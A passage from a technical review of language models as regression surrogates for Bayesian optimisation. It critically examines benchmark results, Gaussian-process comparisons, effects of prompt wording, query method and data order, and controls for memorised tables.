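| Claude 3 Opus | 7.7 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 17.0 | 8.0 |
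| GPT-4 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 13.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 31.8 | 28.7 | 32.8 | 40.5 | 32.6 |
| Linear regression | 1.2 | 16.0 | 25.8 | 10.0 | 12.8 |
| Linear regression with squares and products | 2.5 | 3.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Gradient boosting | 24.8 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 8.5 | 15.0 |
| Random forest | 31.5 | 14.3 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 22.0 |

Claude 3 Opus came second overall, just behind a linear regression that also uses the squares and products of the inputs. It had the best average rank on the new formulas, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data, although the controls for contamination were incomplete. All the language models did much worse on the random networks, which follow no simple formula. Many simulators may be more like those networks than like a Friedman function.

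The Friedman functions also look harder than they are. Vacareanu and colleagues call the second one highly non-linear:

$$y = \sqrt{x_1^2 + \left(x_2 x_3 - \frac{1}{x_2 x_4}\right)^2}.$$

In the benchmark, $x_2$ is always above 125 and $x_4$ is at least 1, so the fraction never exceeds 0.008 and $x_4$ hardly matters. The product $x_2x_3$ averages about 470, while $x_1$ stays below 100, so the output is usually close to $x_2x_3$. A regression with product terms includes $x_2x_3$, and it was the only method to beat Claude on this function. Claude's mean absolute error was 6.4 and GPT-4's was 33, on outputs that average several hundred.

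The conventional methods ran with the default settings of a standard software library and did not include a Gaussian process. Default settings handicap some methods badly. On the linear functions, a support vector machine, another common regression method, had an average rank of 44.8, barely better than the 48.5 for always guessing the mean of the examples. Random forests and gradient boosting predict in steps, and 50 examples give too few steps to follow a straight line, so beating them on a weighted sum is a modest achievement.

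The team ruled out the simplest explanation, that the models copy the outputs of nearby examples. They ran 70 versions of nearest-neighbour regression, which averages the outputs of the closest examples. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet beat all 70 on every function in that comparison. The top nine methods were all language models on every function except the first Friedman one.

### Do more examples help?

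To see whether predictions improve with more data, the team measured cumulative regret, which here means the running total of prediction errors as examples arrive one at a time, not the gap between an optimiser's result and the best possible value. If the error stays constant, the total grows linearly. If the error after $t$ examples shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, the total grows like $\sqrt{t}$, and if it shrinks like $1/t$, the total grows like $\log t$.

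The team fitted all three curves to each model's total and kept the one that fitted best. For Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, the best fit was a square root or a logarithm on six of seven functions, and a straight line on the first Friedman function. For Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, it was a straight line on six of the seven. These results suggest that the larger models' errors fell as examples accumulated, but they are too weak to support Vacareanu and colleagues' conclusion that the most capable models approach the best possible strategy in the long run. Each total averages three runs over a small number of examples, and the best of three curves can still fit poorly.

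A separate test supports this conclusion. GPT-4 received between 20 and 500 examples of five functions, and its error kept falling as the number of examples rose to 500. Across all functions and dataset sizes, it beat a random forest in 92% of comparisons, gradient boosting in 51%, and the regression with squares and products in 40%.

A smaller model on a problem with more inputs gave the opposite result. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, tested GPT-4o-mini on a weighted sum of ten inputs, with a little noise. Ten weights are easy to estimate from 500 examples, yet the extra data made no difference to the language model:

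| Method | Data used | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the mean | 4,000 | 1.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 10 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 20 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 500 | 0.93 |
| Random forest | 4,000 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 4,000 | 0.12 |
| Linear regression | 4,000 | 0.08 |

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the lowest achievable error is 0.08, which linear regression reached. A support vector machine, which had looked nearly useless in the earlier tests, also reached it after the researchers tuned its settings and gave it 80 times as much data. When they drew the ten inputs from a skewed distribution instead, the prompted model's error fell from 0.87 with ten examples to 0.77 with twenty, but was still 0.78 with 500.

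The difficulty seems to depend partly on how many inputs affect the output. In a side test with ten inputs, Vacareanu and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus did worse than linear regression when five inputs affected the output. When three did, it also did worse than random forests and gradient boosting.

### Answering directly, reasoning and running code

All these models answered without working through the problem first. When Vacareanu and colleagues left out the instruction to give only a number, Claude 3 Opus often added an explanation, which did not always match its answer. On the second Friedman function, its explanation described fitting a linear regression and ended with a sum that comes to 4,070.70. Claude gave the result as 436.60, close to the true value of 434.54, so its estimate evidently did not come from the arithmetic it wrote down.

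In another example, the explanation made the answer worse. The function was a rising line with oscillations, and the true value was 30.86. Claude answered 30.91 when asked only for the number. Without that restriction, it described fitting a straight line, which ignores the oscillations, and arrived at 40.69.

These examples come from a model released in 2024 and don't show how current reasoning models, which are trained specifically on long chains of reasoning, would do. A model that can run code could do better still. On the ten-input problem, it could write a linear regression and reach an error of 0.08. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius excluded this use because the regression would then be the surrogate and the language model would only be running it, though that may well be the better arrangement for a practitioner.

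### Learning curves on functions from a Gaussian process

It is hard to know how well an ideal learner would do on the functions above after ten or twenty examples. For functions drawn from a Gaussian process (GP), the ideal learner is a GP with the matching kernel and noise level. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, by Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, uses this to plot learning curves of mean absolute error against the number of examples.

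They used four kernels, where $\delta$ is the distance between two inputs:

$$k_{\text{rough}}(\delta) = \sigma_f^2\, e^{-\delta/\ell}, \qquad k_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \sigma_f^2\, e^{-\delta^2/(2\ell)},$$

each with a length scale $\ell$ of 1 or 8. The rough kernel, called Matérn ½, produces jagged curves with no slope at any point. The smooth one, the squared exponential, produces gently rolling curves. A larger $\ell$ keeps outputs similar over longer distances. The team drew 200 functions from each kernel with one, two, three and four inputs, and evaluated each function at 50 random points between 0 and 29. The prompt listed between 0 and 49 of these points and asked for the noisy output at another. The main subjects were three sizes of Qwen-3, an open-weight family, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

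The team compared the language models with a GP regression on the same data and with the expected error of a rule that copies the output of the nearest example. The language models' errors fell as the number of examples grew, generally approached the GP's error, and stayed well below that of the nearest-neighbour rule. The 14-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models were clearly more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter one but did not differ significantly from each other. On functions with short length scales, the language models beat the GP when there were few examples. A GP with the correct settings can't be beaten on average, so either this was chance or the GP had to estimate some of its settings from those few examples.

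Other model families did much worse. Llama-3.1-70B only occasionally beat the nearest-neighbour rule, and Llama-3.2-3B had errors well above 1, far outside the range of the outputs. Google's Gemma-3 models did better than the Llamas. Mistral's models did very poorly, and the 24-billion-parameter model was much worse than the 7-billion-parameter one.

### How much learning the curves show

How impressive these curves are depends on how much there was to learn. The paper gives both the signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ and the noise variance as 0.001. With those values, the expected absolute errors follow from the normal distribution:

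| Rule | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|
| Knows the function exactly | 0.025 |
| Always answers zero, the mean of the GP | 0.036 |
| Copies an example at almost the same input | 0.036 |
| Copies an example that is too far away to be relevant | 0.050 |

The nearest-neighbour rule can never beat a constant answer of zero here, because the value it copies is itself noisy. Its error has variance $2\sigma_f^2 + 2\sigma_\epsilon^2 - 2k(\delta)$, where $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the noise variance. This is always at least 0.002, the error variance from answering zero. A model could therefore stay well below the nearest-neighbour curve just by learning that the outputs are small and centred on zero. The gap in error between answering zero and knowing the function perfectly is only 0.011, so a curve close to the GP's is weak evidence that the model learned the function's shape. Llama-3.1-70B, which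 rarely beat the nearest-neighbour rule, would usually have done better by answering zero.

The paper's supplement gives no other variances, but several details are inconsistent with the stated ones. The range of possible outputs is given as about 1 in the description of the reinforcement learning, whereas 50 outputs with these variances would typically span about 0.2. The printed formula for the nearest-neighbour error omits a square root that the derivation includes, and as printed it could never exceed 0.0032, far below the noise. If the signal variance was 1, the value the team used in a later analysis, answering zero would give an error of 0.8, and an error close to the GP's would be strong evidence of learning. It isn't clear from the published text which signal variance is correct.

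The results for several inputs are hard to interpret for a related reason. With four inputs, even an ideal learner could hardly improve on answering zero, yet Akata and colleagues considered the accuracy there particularly impressive and found no noticeable difference in error from functions of one input. The 49 random points lie in a four-dimensional cube with sides of 29, where a point is typically about 7 from its nearest neighbour. By the printed formula, outputs at points that far apart have a correlation of only about 0.05 under the kernel used for this comparison, the smooth one with the long length scale.

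*Large Language Models Are Good In-Context Function Learners* (Voudouris, Akata and Schulz, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, has a similar problem. The researchers gave small Llama models up to 199 examples and reported that every model ended with an absolute error below 2 and approached the theoretical minimum. Their kernel has a variance of 1, so always answering zero would already give an absolute error between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the noise. They also found that the models learned smoother functions more accurately, which is expected of any good learner.

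### Do the models expect rough functions?

A learner with few examples has to rely on its own expectations about the function. To infer the language models' expectations, Akata and colleagues borrowed a method from cognitive science. For each prompt, they computed the predictive distributions of several Gaussian processes with different kernels and recorded the log density each assigned to the language model's answer. The kernel with the highest average log density encodes the expectations that best match the model's answers.

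For functions of one input, the answers scored highest under the rough kernel and lowest under the smooth one, whether the functions were rough or smooth. This was true for all three sizes of Qwen-3 and for Gemma and Llama models. The team calls this a bias towards rough functions and contrasts it with research suggesting that people expect smooth ones.

However, the method favours rough kernels whatever the model does. A rough kernel lets the function change quickly between examples, so its error bars are wider and an answer far from the prediction lowers its score less. Suppose both GPs make the same prediction and the model's answer is 0.3 away from it. If the smooth GP has a standard deviation of 0.05 there and the rough one 0.5, the log densities are −15.9 and −0.4, so the rough kernel scores much higher.

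Akata and colleagues discovered this themselves by running the analysis on GPs whose kernels they knew. Even when a GP with the smooth kernel predicted smooth functions, its predictions scored much higher under the rough kernel. The team then added the same extra variance, estimated from the data, to every kernel's error bars, so that the score would depend mostly on the distance between predictions. With this correction, the language models' answers matched the smoother kernels better, though the result depended partly on the test functions. Among smooth kernels, the answers still fitted short length scales better than long ones, which suggests roughness, but random errors in otherwise smooth predictions could produce the same pattern.

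With more inputs, the preference reversed even without the correction. For two inputs an intermediate kernel scored highest, and for three or four the smooth one did. The team suggests that the models expect more regularity in higher dimensions, but a simpler explanation is the width of the error bars. With four inputs, the 14-billion model's answers scored about −0.74 each under the smooth kernel and −0.88 under the rough one. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 has a log density of −0.92 at its centre. The GPs had a signal variance of 1, and with so few nearby examples their error bars were almost that wide. All the answers were therefore near the centre, where the narrowest distribution scores highest.

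Asking a language model to invent functions measures something different from examining the errors in its predictions, and it gives a very different impression of what the model expects. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), about 75% of the functions that a model generated were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic, none of which are rough. The linear ones mostly sloped upwards from near zero.

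### Training on functions from a known kernel

Akata and colleagues then trained the models on one-input functions from the smooth kernel with the long length scale, where the original models had scored lowest. They kept the original weights fixed and trained small matrices added to each layer. Supervised fine-tuning used the usual cross-entropy loss, while reinforcement learning rewarded each answer according to how close it was to the true value. Both methods lowered the error on new functions towards the GP's.

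The effect on the models' expectations was less consistent. The table shows the average log density of the answers under the smooth kernel after 2,000 training steps. Numbers closer to zero mean a better match.

| Model | Test functions | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| Qwen-3-8B | rough | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
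| Qwen-3-14B | smooth | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| Qwen-3-14B | rough | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score in all four rows, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it on rough functions for both models. The team sees this as some evidence that reinforcement learning teaches something more general and that supervised fine-tuning memorises the training functions. However, a good predictor of rough functions shouldn't behave like a GP with a smooth kernel, so a higher score on rough functions doesn't necessarily mean better predictions.

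The scores are also extreme. If the GP's error bar is as narrow as the noise, an answer that scores −6,390 is about 3.6 away from the GP's prediction, or 80 times the spread of the outputs at the stated variances. Either a few wild answers dominate the averages or the outputs were on a larger scale than the paper states. Training may have improved the scores mainly by making wild answers rarer. The results for Llama-3.1-8B support this. Both methods raised its score under every kernel and smoothed its learning curves, and the team attributes the higher scores to less noise in the predictions. Such training could be useful for a surrogate even if it teaches the model nothing about smoothness, because it needs no simulator runs and functions from a GP take almost no computation to generate.

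## Experiments on prompt wording, query method and order of data

Anyone using a language model as a surrogate must decide how to word the prompt, whether to ask about candidates one at a time, and in what order to list past results. With a Gaussian process, the last two choices make no difference. Lei and Cooper kept the observations fixed and varied each choice in turn to see how it affected the predictions and uncertainties an optimiser would receive. Most of their functions have one input between −5 and 5 and come from simple families, such as straight lines, parabolas, sine waves, bell curves and S-shaped logistic curves. The models, which included GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B, usually received only a few exact points and had to answer with numbers alone, without reasoning first.

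### Measuring what the data leave open

Lei and Cooper collect the members of a family $\mathcal{F}$ that agree with every observation in the data $D$ into a sample-consistent set:

$$\mathcal{H}(D;\mathcal{F}) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : f(x_i) = y_i \ \text{for every}\ (x_i, y_i) \in D \}.$$

To measure how much these functions disagree, they draw many random parameter settings, keep the curves that pass within a small tolerance of the data, and compute the variance of those curves at each input. A good surrogate should be least certain where this variance is largest. The test is Spearman's rank correlation between the model's uncertainty and the variance, over a grid of $m$ inputs. If there are no ties,

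$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of input $j$. Suppose the family is straight lines, the only observation is $y = 1$ at $x = 0$, and three lines remain, with slopes −1, 0 and 1.

| Input | Possible values | Variance (rank) | Model's uncertainty (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 (1) | 0.1 (1) |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.67 (2) | 0.4 (3) |
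| 2 | −1, 1, 3 | 2.67 (3) | 0.3 (2) |
| 3 | −2, 1, 4 | 6 (4) | 0.8 (4) |

Two ranks are each off by one, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Multiplying every uncertainty by ten would not change $\rho$, so the test does not detect uniform overconfidence. It does detect an error bar that is too narrow at one input relative to the others, which can send a search to the wrong candidate. The test does not check whether the predictions are right, and it can't be run on a real simulator because the experimenter must know the function's family.

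### Statements about the function act as a prior

The first experiment used six prompt wordings. They described the function as unknown, described it as nonlinear, named the true family, added a hint about its shape, gave the exact parameters, or named a wrong family. Lei and Cooper then checked which family best fitted each set of answers and computed the NRMSE.

Naming the right function family improved both measures, and naming a wrong one made both worse than saying the function was unknown. Calling the function "nonlinear" hardly affected the fit. With more correct detail, the models recovered the family more often, although a prompt with the exact parameters contains the whole formula, so the model only has to do the arithmetic. GPT-4o and Qwen tended to become more confident as the description grew, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B became less confident when the formula was complex.

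Stating the family works somewhat like choosing a kernel for a GP. When Lei and Cooper gave the models no observations, the answers still formed patterns such as straight or steadily rising lines. Asking a model to describe its default pattern is unreliable. In some trials, a model's numerical answers followed a rising line, but the same model labelled the trend "unclear" or even falling.

In real problems, most of the prior information comes from variable names. *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) altered the names in 20 scientific datasets and tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The table shows how much each version of the names raised the median R-squared, compared with the same five examples without names.

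| Names in the prompt | Gain in median R-squared |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.343 |
| Correct, but with the values rescaled | 0.234 |
| From the same dataset, attached to the wrong columns | 0.046 |
| From an unrelated field | −0.063 |

Names helped because they matched the numbers beside them. Telling the models to treat the names as informative added only another 0.014. With 100 examples, the gain from correct names fell to 0.04, as expected if the names act as a prior, which matters less as data accumulate.

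Ma and colleagues also tested what happens when the names and the data disagree, using physical formulas with two inputs. At first, the two inputs had the same value in every example. For kinetic energy, $\tfrac12 m v^2$, examples with equal mass and speed fit $\tfrac12 m^2 v$ just as well, so only the names indicate which quantity to square. The models followed the names, and swapping the names reversed the predicted relation. As the team replaced more of the examples with ones that contradicted the names, the predictions moved gradually towards the examples. In four of the five models, this shift was consistent with Bayesian updating.

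Names can also affect predictions when they carry no information, so a change in predictions after renaming an input doesn't always mean the model has used relevant knowledge. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius renamed the inputs of their ten-input weighted sum from "X0", "X1" and so on to "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on. With ten examples, GPT-4o-mini's error changed by 26% when the inputs were normally distributed and by 82% when their distribution was skewed.

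### Separate queries, joint queries and a warning

Lei and Cooper next compared pointwise querying (one prompt per input) with joint querying (one prompt for the whole list of inputs). They gave six models two observations from a bell curve or a logistic curve and sampled 50 sets of answers from each model per condition. Some prompts included a warning that many functions of the stated family could still fit the points. As a control, others included a warning that colour, texture and smell can matter when discussing food.

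With pointwise querying, the relevant warning made the answers vary more where the data constrained them less, while the warning about food changed little. Most answers remained consistent with the stated family. Even without a warning, separately produced answers formed smooth curves, which suggests a strong default shape. For bell curves, the predictions rarely rose above about 1 and often put the two observed points on opposite sides of the peak, though both could have been on the same side.

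Joint querying weakened the effect of the warning. It also produced more values that don't lie on any curve of the stated family passing through both observations. Lei and Cooper attribute this to errors that carry forward from one value to the next. A model could give high probability to every token in a list and still produce very different lists on different runs, so an error bar based on token probabilities could be much narrower than one based on repeated sampling.

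The rank correlations followed the same pattern. With a neutral prompt, they were often weak or negative. A negative correlation means that the model tended to be more certain where the data left more uncertainty. The warning improved the correlations under pointwise querying for every measure of uncertainty the researchers used, but did much less under joint querying.

Requeima and colleagues had found joint querying better, but they scored the probability of the true values, usually with more observations, whereas Lei and Cooper looked at fidelity to two points and a stated family. Biggs and Willis (2026), in *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression*, found that the better method depends on the task. Their mean absolute errors, with Qwen-3.6-27B, were:

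| Task | Pointwise | Joint | Pointwise plus a small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight segments with a sudden change | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Periodic function with a linear trend | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| Atmospheric CO₂ at Mauna Loa | 0.84 | 1.91 | 0.80 |

Joint querying was almost perfect on the first task, where the description in the prompt nearly determined the answer. On the other two it was less accurate and overconfident. These tests asked for 51 to 64 values. In a separate test on a periodic function with a trend, some of the 80 sampled curves diverged from the data when the list reached 96 values, and most did at 256. Many of the diverging curves settled into a straight trend that contradicted the data. The last column shows Biggs and Willis's remedy, which keeps the pointwise answers and combines them using a small network that learned from Gaussian-process samples how neighbouring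 values vary together.

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) found that the number of rows classified per call made little difference. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a table of labelled rows and asked it to classify the test rows in one, two or four calls. The scores were 0.422, 0.412 and 0.407 respectively, on a scale where 0 means always guessing the most common class and 1 matches the best conventional method. But the smallest batches still held a quarter of the test rows, so the experiment didn't test classifying one row per call.

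For an optimiser that ranks many candidates, pointwise querying is the safer default on this evidence, although it takes more calls.

### The order of the data

An optimiser adds results one at a time, so Lei and Cooper also tested how predictions change as data arrive. They revealed 20 points of a function one by one and, after each, queried the model separately at 41 inputs. They recorded its accuracy and its average confidence, taken from the token probabilities. The same 20 points came in three orders: most informative first, least informative first, or random. A point was more informative the more it reduced a GP's uncertainty. In two further conditions, they inserted a false observation, either halfway through or near the end, at the input where the GP was most certain. Each condition had 60 runs, ten for each of six function families.

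The model's confidence fell at first and later recovered. It reached its minimum early when informative points came first. When they came last, confidence stayed high for longer while predictions improved little. A false observation abruptly reduced accuracy, which recovered least when that observation came late. The confidence of a GP with a fixed kernel rose steadily on the same sequences.

Lei and Cooper argue that the dip can't come from the data alone, because each new exact observation can only remove functions from the consistent set. This means the range of possible values can't widen, but their variance still can. Suppose 99 functions give 0 at some input and one gives 10, so the variance is about 1. If the next observation rules out 98 of the 99, the two remaining functions give 0 and 10, and the variance is 25. A careful learner can therefore become less certain after a surprise.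 The comparison with the GP doesn't settle the question either, because the error bar of a GP with a fixed kernel can't widen, whatever values are observed.

The dependence on order is harder to defend, because after 20 steps all three orders without a false point have given the model the same information. A Gaussian process ends in the same state each time, but the language model did not.

Liu, Yang and Adomavicius measured the effect of this on accuracy in their weighted sum task by reversing the list of examples. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's mean absolute error for inputs with a skewed distribution. Always guessing the mean gives an error of 1.59.

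| Examples | Original order | Reversed | Reversed, with a note that the order means nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 1.48 | 1.26 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

With ten examples, reversing the list removed most of the advantage over guessing the mean, and the note recovered only part of it. The same treatment changed a random forest's error by 0.15%. The language-model figures come from a single dataset, and the effect was smaller elsewhere, at 34% for GPT-4o-mini with ten normally distributed examples and 10% for Llama-3-8B on the skewed data. In Llama, the first and last examples had more influence on the answer than those in the middle, as measured by attention weights, which may explain part of the effect.

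Order also matters outside regression. *Order Matters* (2025) tested 15 models to compare the effect of reordering examples with the effect of choosing different ones. Accuracy varied across orderings with a standard deviation of 1 to 4 percentage points, nearly as much as it varied across different choices of examples. For GPT-5 Nano, reordering had a slightly larger effect than changing the examples (2.3 points against 2.0).

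An analyst can deal with the effect of data order in two ways. One is to sort the data by distance, as Requeima and colleagues do, which at least replaces an accidental order with a useful one. The other is to average the predictions over several orders. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) show in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that the loss of the averaged prediction is never greater than the average loss of the single orders. For example, if one order gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.8, their losses (minus the logarithm of the probability) average 0.92, while the averaged probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Averaging requires one query per order for every prediction.

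### Digits, columns and stated intervals

The number of decimals matters much less than the order of the data. In Liu, Yang and Adomavicius's tests with normally distributed inputs, cutting the inputs from 15 decimals to 10 changed GPT-4o-mini's error by between 0.3% and 5.7%. Garnelo and Czarnecki rounded every input to one, four or eight decimals and found no effect on Claude's classifications. Rounding therefore saves tokens with little effect on accuracy, provided that it doesn't erase differences between candidates.

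When Garnelo and Czarnecki spread the same data over more input columns, Claude's accuracy fell, while eight conventional classifiers stayed level or improved. With about 16 columns or more, Claude did no better than guessing the most common class on most datasets. This limits how far Lei and Cooper's results on one-input functions apply to simulators with many inputs.

Newer models still state intervals that are too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about future quantities, such as the annual silver deficit, and gave them access to a searchable collection of news articles. The intervals contained the truth 79% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 75% for GPT-5.4 and 62% for DeepSeek v3.2. For most models, this rate exceeded 80% when the true value lay between 1 and 10 and fell below 65% when it exceeded 100,000, so a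 change of units might improve a surrogate's intervals. All the models gave wider intervals, relative to the quantity, where their estimates were further off. That is encouraging for optimisation, which depends on relative uncertainty, but the questions included no input-output pairs to learn from.

### Three optimisation tests

Lei and Cooper then tested whether these differences affect the results of a search by using the language model as the surrogate in Bayesian optimisation, with ten runs per condition. The acquisition function took its uncertainty from the token probabilities.

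The Branin function is a standard two-input test problem that appears in many papers and software manuals. GPT-4o started with five results and chose three of 80 random candidates in each of ten rounds. Although the prompt called the function unknown, GPT-4o with pointwise querying reached lower regret than a GP. This advantage disappeared when Lei and Cooper distorted the function to move its best points and picked starting points where the old and new versions had almost the same value. GPT-4o had probably been relying on its knowledge of the original function, although the distorted version may also have been harder for other reasons.

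Pointwise querying beat joint querying in this study, and the warning about ambiguity helped on the distorted function. The gain may have come more from better predictions than from better uncertainty estimates. Branin's values span about 300 over this region, and if the researchers left them unscaled, the uncertainty term added only a few units to each candidate's score.

The second test tuned ten settings of XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient boosting, to predict house prices in California. Qwen3.5-397B chose among 128 configurations, starting with three results and adding 20. The prompt gave the dataset's numbers of rows and columns but not its name. Pointwise querying reduced regret fastest at first, but SMAC3, an optimiser that uses a random forest as its surrogate, finished best. By the end, pointwise and joint querying were nearly equal.

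**Battery electrodes.** GPT-5.4 chose the thickness and porosity of a battery's positive electrode from 200 simulated designs, again with three starting results and up to 20 more. The score rewarded high energy density in both slow and fast discharge. Five designs scored at least 0.95, the best scored 1.21, and 170 scored 0.20 or less. One prompt included the guidance that low porosity helps in slow discharge and that porosity matters more in fast discharge. Lei and Cooper call this guidance a warning too, but it is about batteries and does not mention ambiguity.

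| Method | Final regret, XGBoost | Final regret, battery |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, pointwise, with physics guidance | not applicable | 0.0500 |
| SMAC3 | 0.0043 | 0.0574 |
| Language model, pointwise | 0.0107 | 0.1310 |
| Language model, joint | 0.0108 | not tested |
| TPE, which models where good results tend to lie | 0.0217 | 0.2284 |
| Random choice | 0.0141 | 0.2696 |
| GP with expected improvement | 0.0087 | 0.2718 |

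The language model found the best design in eight of ten runs with the guidance and five without it, while SMAC3 found it in six. Ten runs are too few to show that the language model with guidance is better than SMAC3. The language model also had more information than a standard optimiser uses, since its prompt contained the scoring formula and the separate slow and fast results of every past design. The GP was a weak baseline here. It did no better than random choice, perhaps because the scores jump between designs and a GP normally assumes smooth changes.

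Lei and Cooper used a different model for each task, so the ranking across tasks can't show whether GPT-5.4 did well because of the battery problem or because it is a stronger model. Most of their tasks had no noise, whereas repeated laboratory measurements differ, and a surrogate has to separate real differences from noise.

Their models also answered without reasoning step by step. Other studies suggest that reasoning would help somewhat with uncertainty but not much with accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that extended reasoning did not substantially improve accuracy when the model was given five examples. Qin and Andriushchenko found that higher reasoning effort raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5's 90% intervals from 65% to 73%, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Biggs and Willis let Qwen reason before predicting, and its long joint answers still diverged from the data.

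## Benchmarks on real data, and the problem of memorised answers

Unlike the test functions, real tables have named columns with units, inputs that are often correlated, and an unknown amount of noise in their outputs. Surrogates are used on data like this in practice, but a good score on it is harder to interpret because a language model can get one in several ways. If it predicts people's yearly medical bills from their age, weight and smoking habits, for example, it might infer the relation from the rows in the prompt, use a link between smoking and higher bills that it learned in training, or reproduce bills it memorised because the table was in its training data.

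Memorised answers don't help with a new simulator, because nobody has published its outputs. General knowledge helps only if the new system resembles something people have written about, but the ability to learn from the prompt helps with any system. A score on a public table doesn't show how much each of these contributes, so researchers change the table or the prompt and measure the effect on the error.

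### Hiding the names and randomising the outputs

Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on three public tables. One gives Indian students' chances of admission to graduate programmes, along with their grades and two test scores. Another gives Americans' yearly medical costs, with smoking status, body mass index and age. The last gives prices of used Toyotas and Maseratis, with fuel economy, mileage and a marker for the make. From each table, the team set aside 100 rows for prompts and 300 for testing, and asked for a number without an explanation. The prompts came in four versions:

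- **Named:** 10, 30 or 100 example rows with their real column names.
- **Anonymised:** the same rows, with the columns renamed "Feature 1", "Feature 2" and "Output".
- **Randomised:** the real names, but with random numbers from a normal distribution in place of the true outputs.
- **Direct question:** no example rows, only the new case and the mean and standard deviation of the outputs.

When the models were asked directly, most of their answers about admissions were no better than always guessing the mean, which the prompt supplied. They did better on medical costs and cars. In a variant that allowed an explanation, GPT-4 estimated the price of a Maserati with zero mileage. Its explanation was that a new luxury car should cost one standard deviation more than average, and its answer, $92,294, was exactly the sum of the mean and standard deviation in the prompt. The estimate relied on general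 knowledge for the direction of the adjustment and on the prompt for its size. Allowing explanations did not make the answers more accurate overall.

The randomised prompts gave the worst results, and 100 random rows led to larger errors than ten. The models were following the examples, since a model that ignored them and relied on what it knew about smokers or Maseratis would have done about as well as with the direct question. Following random examples can increase the error a lot, because a model that copied one of the random outputs would have about twice the mean squared error of one that always guessed the mean. Earlier studies of text classification had found that random labels in the examples hardly mattered. Nafar and colleagues suggest that the models' prior knowledge dominated in those easier tasks and hid any learning from the labels.

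Prompts with real column names consistently gave lower errors than prompts with anonymous ones. The gap was wide with ten rows and had almost closed with 100, much as Ma and colleagues found with scientific datasets. When the team replaced each name with an unrelated one of the same type, such as "Married" for "Smoker" (both yes-or-no columns), the errors matched those of the anonymised prompt.

To measure the benefit of names, the team computed how much of the anonymised prompt's error they removed:

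$$\text{gain} = 100 \times \frac{|\hat{y}_{\text{anon}} - y| - |\hat{y}_{\text{named}} - y|}{|\hat{y}_{\text{anon}} - y|}.$$

The gain is the percentage by which the named prompt reduces the anonymised prompt's error. For example, if the anonymised prompt misses a medical bill by $4,000 and the named one misses it by $3,000, the gain is 25%. The median gain was close to zero for admissions under almost all conditions. For the other two tables, the gain was largest with few examples.

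The team also compared the models with ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its weights small, and a random forest. With ten rows, and to a lesser extent with 30, the named prompts generally beat both. With 100 rows, all the methods had similar errors. So the names helped most when data were scarce, as they are for a surrogate of a slow simulator. However, the experiment can't show whether the benefit came from knowledge or recall, because "Smoker" helps a model that knows about smoking and would equally help one that had memorised the table.

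Sorting the example rows by output increased the errors, and the increase was larger with 100 rows than with ten. Ascending order raised the average prediction and descending order lowered it, as if the models were continuing the sequence. An optimiser that lists its past results from worst to best may therefore get inflated predictions.

### Can a model recognise a table from its numbers alone?

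Vacareanu and colleagues had tried to avoid contamination by using formulas without names and drawing new inputs for every test. Nafar and colleagues argue that this was not enough, because the formulas were either the well-known Friedman functions or close to familiar expressions. Their example is

$$y = 10x + \sin(5\pi x) + \cos(6\pi x),$$

which they say a model can treat as $10x$. The two waves never add or subtract more than 2, so once $x$ is above 10, the shortcut is wrong by at most 2%. This is a fair objection to the difficulty of the test, but it is weaker as a claim about memory. A model that finds the slope of 10 in fifty examples has learned it from the examples, which is what the test was meant to measure.

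Their other argument comes from their own anonymised prompts. With 100 rows, extra columns improved the language models more than they improved ridge regression or the random forest, and the improvement did not depend on how important each column was. The admissions table, which the team considers least likely to be in the models' training text, did not show this pattern. They conjecture that the other two tables were in that text and that the models recognised the numbers despite the anonymised prompts.

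The admissions table is poor evidence for this, though. Its three inputs all have correlations above 0.8 with one another, and a random forest gives the second and third almost no importance, so extra columns could hardly have helped any method, whether or not the model had been trained on the data. The table has also been public since 2019, so the models may well have been trained on it. Models might still recognise data from numbers alone, since a row that pairs 16 miles per gallon and no mileage with a price of $95,595 is quite distinctive, but these results don't establish that they do.

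Hiding names is therefore an incomplete control. Nafar and colleagues recommend data from outside the United States and distributions that don't resemble common formulas. Private data and data released after the model's training ended are stronger controls.

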